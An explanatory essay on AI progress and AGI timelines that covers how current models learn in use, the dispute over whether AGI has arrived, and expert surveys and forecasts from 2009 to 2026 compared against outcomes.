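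OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

### What these systems learn while in use

Hutter's program started each game with no information about it and updated its predictions after every bit of experience. The models of 2026 do most of their learning before anyone uses them. During pretraining, they learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing and code. Then they attempt many problems, and reinforcement learning makes the behaviour that received high scores more likely. Both stages adjust the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. After that, the developer usually stops changing them, so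 a model that has worked on a project for a month has the same weights as on the first day.

Instead, the *context* (the text and images the model can currently draw on) changes, along with any notes its harness stores. In the humanoid test, Artificial Analysis isolated this kind of learning by keeping only the files the model had written, including its notes, code and reusable skills, after the five practice episodes. Each new scene began with a fresh copy of the model and those files, so anything it had learned but not written down was lost. Files store facts and procedures well, but they are probably a poor way to store a skill such as judging how firmly to hold a plate.

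Two research methods from January 2026 change the weights as well. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) trains a model while it works on a single problem:

1. The model proposes solutions.
2. A program scores them.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights in favour of what worked, and the model tries again.

The method set new records on almost every problem the researchers tried, including some in mathematics and code for graphics processors, using an openly available model and a few hundred dollars per problem. But it is designed to find one excellent solution to a single problem, not to make the model better at the next one.

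*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, that a network often loses old skills when it learns new ones. A model usually answers better with an expert's example in its context, so the method uses those better answers to train the model to do well without the example. One model learned several skills in a row this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. People still had to supply the examples and decide when to train, whereas Hutter's agent learned from whatever happened to it.

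Today's models are more general than anyone in 2012 had reason to expect, and less able to keep learning. A single set of weights can prove theorems, write software and operate a robot, while the Atari agents needed a new network for each game. But an agent that learns from experience, as Hutter conceived it, should still be improving after a year of use, and notes alone may not be enough for that.

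### Whether the games predicted this

Some of the results outside games could have been predicted from the game experiments alone. Reinforcement learning, the method behind the Atari agents, has driven much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics. It works well there because a computer can score each attempt, as it could in Breakout. The weakness at judging research was therefore predictable too, since nobody has an automatic way to score how promising an idea is. Search also proved useful outside games. A system that tries thousands of proofs and keeps the one that passes is searching much as a game-playing program does, although the models propose far better candidates than random play would.

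Pretraining on language developed outside the early theory and game-playing research. DQN and Agent57 learned from their own play and used no human writing. Hutter's theory is closer to pretraining because it treats prediction as central to intelligence, and his prize for compressing text from Wikipedia rewarded much the same skill that pretraining develops. But neither the theory nor the game results showed that predicting human text would give a system so much useful knowledge.

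Progress also didn't follow the order Hutter listed, from arcade games to virtual worlds to real problems. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics when it still scored under 8% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and specialist networks still usually beat general models at Atari. Systems did not have to master arcade games before they could do useful work. Success at those games was evidence that reinforcement learning scales, but poor evidence about which abilities would arrive next.

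### Has AGI already arrived?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that it does. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, with individual people as the standard. This definition does not require perfection, since no person is perfect, or expertise in every field, or a humanlike way of thinking. Under it, it does not matter that a model needed far more text than a child to acquire its abilities. The proofs and robot tests later that year strengthened their case.

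Gary Marcus disagrees, and in September he did not accept GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games as proof of AGI. The definition he co-wrote with Hendrycks and colleagues requires parity with people on every ability, including long-term memory. Under this definition, a brilliant mathematical proof can't make up for a missing ability, whereas Chen and colleagues can treat the same gap as a shortcoming that any intelligent being might have.

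Each side has an answer to the other's best evidence. Chen and colleagues can point out that many intelligent people would also fail Epoch AI's standard for employees. Marcus can reply that a person who proved a famous conjecture would not usually need to start each day from written notes. Marcus's reply seems stronger if AGI means a machine that can take over the range of work people do, because most jobs require someone to learn on the job and notice when a plan is bad. If the term only means broad competence at intellectual tasks, Chen and colleagues have the better case, and the models of late 2026 are well beyond those available when they made it.

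## Surveys and forecasts by researchers

Hutter set no date for AGI, but many of his colleagues did. In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers who hoped to build general intelligence and who often discussed theories like AIXI. *AGI-09 Survey*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports median estimates of a 10% chance that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. A machine passes if it converses in writing so well that a judge can't tell it from a person.

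The attendees thought that an extra $100 billion of funding would change these dates by only a few years. (A typo turned the sum into $1 billion on some of the forms.) They apparently believed that the field lacked ideas more than money, but much of the progress since then has depended on expensive computing power. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports strong disagreement about both the dates and the order of milestones, including whether a machine would do Nobel-quality science before or after it reached the level of a third-grader. Uncertainty about the order was reasonable, since the models of 2026 can prove famous conjectures but rarely succeed at loading a dishwasher.

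### From one conference to thousands of authors

People who attend a conference on AGI presumably think it can be built. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to reach a wider range of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. About 31% of those invited (170 people) replied, and their median year for a 50% chance was 2040.

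The wider sample still leaned towards enthusiasts. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the 170 came from an AGI conference, while 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. In AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the AGI group's median was 2040, compared with 2048 for people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 2050 for members of the Greek AI association. For the 29 highly cited researchers, the funder Coefficient Giving lists a median of 2050 and a mean of 2072, with a standard deviation of 110 years. (AI Impacts gives this group a median of 2040, but all three of its dates for the group match those for the combined sample, so this may be a copying error.) Selection therefore seems to have moved the median by about ten years, which is small compared with the disagreement among the experts.

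Enthusiasts were also more likely to reply. The response rate was 65% in the AGI group and 10% in the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) had warned in the invitation that the answers would "only reflect the actual views of researchers if we get nearly everybody" to respond.

AI Impacts and its collaborators avoided picking an enthusiastic group by writing to every author at two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of 1,634 authors replied in 2016. The survey also set a higher standard, asking when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by about 2061. A machine could do most jobs as well as a typical worker long before it did everything better and more cheaply, so the definition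 probably explains some of the extra delay. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the group changed the definition partly because it feared people had read earlier versions as describing a fairly low level of performance.

Other researchers ran a similar survey in 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and AI Impacts repeated its own in 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | What the machine must do | 50% chance by |
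|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | – | Pass a Turing test | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 296 | 20% | Every or almost every task people do now | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | About 700 | 17% | As in 2016 | 2060 |
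| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The rows from 2016 on are the most comparable. The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, though in those years Agent57 learned to beat the professional tester at all 57 Atari games and OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. The 2019 survey questioned some of the 2016 respondents again, and their combined date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the sample was too small for the change to be statistically significant. In the fourteen months between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the forecast moved 13 years closer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) drew on authors from six venues instead of two, which may account for some of the change, but most of the questions were identical. Judging by these surveys, language models changed researchers' expectations much more than success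 at games did.

### The same question in other words

The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for every *task*. This makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that can do every task can do every occupation.

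AI Impacts put the two questions to different respondents, so individuals did not contradict themselves. It says that the two questions always get very different answers. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have brought practical difficulties to mind. But nobody knows which answer is closer to what researchers believe after careful thought.

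The survey contains another inconsistency of the same kind. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, respondents gave a 25% chance that machines would do every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Doing every task includes doing that job, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first.

Even when the question wording is fixed, the published date depends on statistical choices. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a smooth curve to each person's points and decide how to combine the curves. A shift between two surveys that used the same questions and methods is therefore more informative than either survey's date.

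### What AAAI's respondents doubted

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field, along with a survey of 475 people, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. According to van der Weij's summary, 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The question covered current AI approaches in general, although The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models.

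The question also had no date, so researchers could have answered "very unlikely" whether they expected one new idea in 2026 and AGI in 2030 or expected AGI to take two centuries. The result is compatible with another survey from 2025, reported by Tech Brew (2025), in which 51% of respondents agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, again with no date specified.

It is also hard to say when an approach stops being "current". Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers was already in use by March 2025, and it has since improved models much more than most people expected. But the AAAI report listed continual learning and long-term memory among the missing abilities, and the models of late 2026 still depend on written notes for both. The 76% may have been right that something more was needed, even if many of them underestimated what scaling alone would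 achieve.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the April and May answers, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

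These dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), or at about 2057. This calculation is rough because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly. The panel also predicted when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

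The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a much earlier arrival. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

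The AI Futures Project sets a higher standard than the panel, a system that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, yet its forecasters expect it decades sooner. Different definitions therefore can't explain the gap between these forecasts, but timing may explain part of it, since the panel answered before the autumn's results. The forecasters' main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

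Other predictions do not define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ended its October predictions with "AGI 2027" without specifying what would count. The report does publish grades for its own predictions each year. Of the ten from 2025, two were graded correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

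Nobody can yet grade most forecasts of AGI, but many forecasts of smaller milestones have come due.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1958) | By 1968 | 1997 |
| Machines can do any work a person can (Simon, 1965) | By 1985 | Not by 1985 |
| AI beats professional testers at all Atari games (AI Impacts survey, 2016) | About 2025 | 2020, on the 57 standard games |
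| A robot folds laundry as well as a shop worker (same survey) | About 2022 | Not by 2022 |
| AI makes radiologists obsolete (Hinton, 2016) | By 2021 | Not by 2021 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (AI Impacts survey, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI scores 14% on a set of hard programming tasks (expert panel, late 2025) | 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

The famous early predictions gave dates that were far too early. Most of the examples in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) made this mistake, but the site collects only failures, so it cannot show how often forecasters were right. A 1972 poll by the AI researcher Donald Michie produced more cautious estimates. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* reports that its 67 respondents gave a median answer of 50 years, or 2022. If one accepts the argument that AGI had arrived by early 2026, this was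 a remarkably good forecast, though the respondents had only a few intervals to choose from.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of results and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while experts did somewhat better. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. The largest error was in mathematics. More than 1,000 researchers predicted when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's model settled the Navier–Stokes question less than two years after they answered.

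Todd judges that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record, with one success in five settled predictions. However, it deliberately selects the loudest claims and counts a prediction as missed even if it came true a year late.

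Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would progress in mathematics, programming and games, and overestimated how soon it would progress in physical work and replace whole occupations. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. This record is a good reason to expect further surprises on tasks that a program can score, but a weaker reason to change the forecast date for a machine that can do everything.

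### Who answers, and what they know

Non-response alone could skew the results. Suppose that half of the 15% who replied in 2023 expected machines to do every task by 2047, but only 30% of those who did not reply would have agreed. The share among everyone invited would then be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30% = 33%. The 30% figure is invented, and the bias could equally run the other way.

The experts surveyed also have different backgrounds. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the 277 experts who answered an earlier round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 57 people from industry and 97 staff of policy think tanks. An economist may know more than a computer scientist about how quickly firms adopt a technology, but less about what the next model will be able to do.

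Some forecasters have a stake in the dates they give. Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and he runs a company that needs investors to believe in rapid progress. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts such claims with the panel's later dates. The AI Futures Project argues for a pause in development, and an early date makes that pause more urgent. These interests don't show that the forecasts are wrong, and company leaders may see results before anyone else.

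Repeated surveys are good evidence of what a profession believes and how it reacts to results. They are most informative when the same people answer twice, because a change in the sample then cannot explain a change in the answer. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the panel's question about AI's importance in 2040, and 74% of them stayed within one point of their earlier answer on a ten-point scale. The average rose by only 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, during nine months in which benchmark scores repeatedly exceeded their forecasts.

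Agreement between surveys is weaker evidence than it seems. AI Impacts suggests that people give similar dates mostly because they talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also points out that AI experts have no track record of predicting AGI itself, so nobody can check whether the things they call 50% likely happen half the time.

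A good record on near-term questions makes a forecast more credible, but the forecast can still go wrong soon afterwards. Todd estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, making it one of the most accurate forecasts of its time. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the amount of AI-driven acceleration they inferred from METR's estimate three months later.
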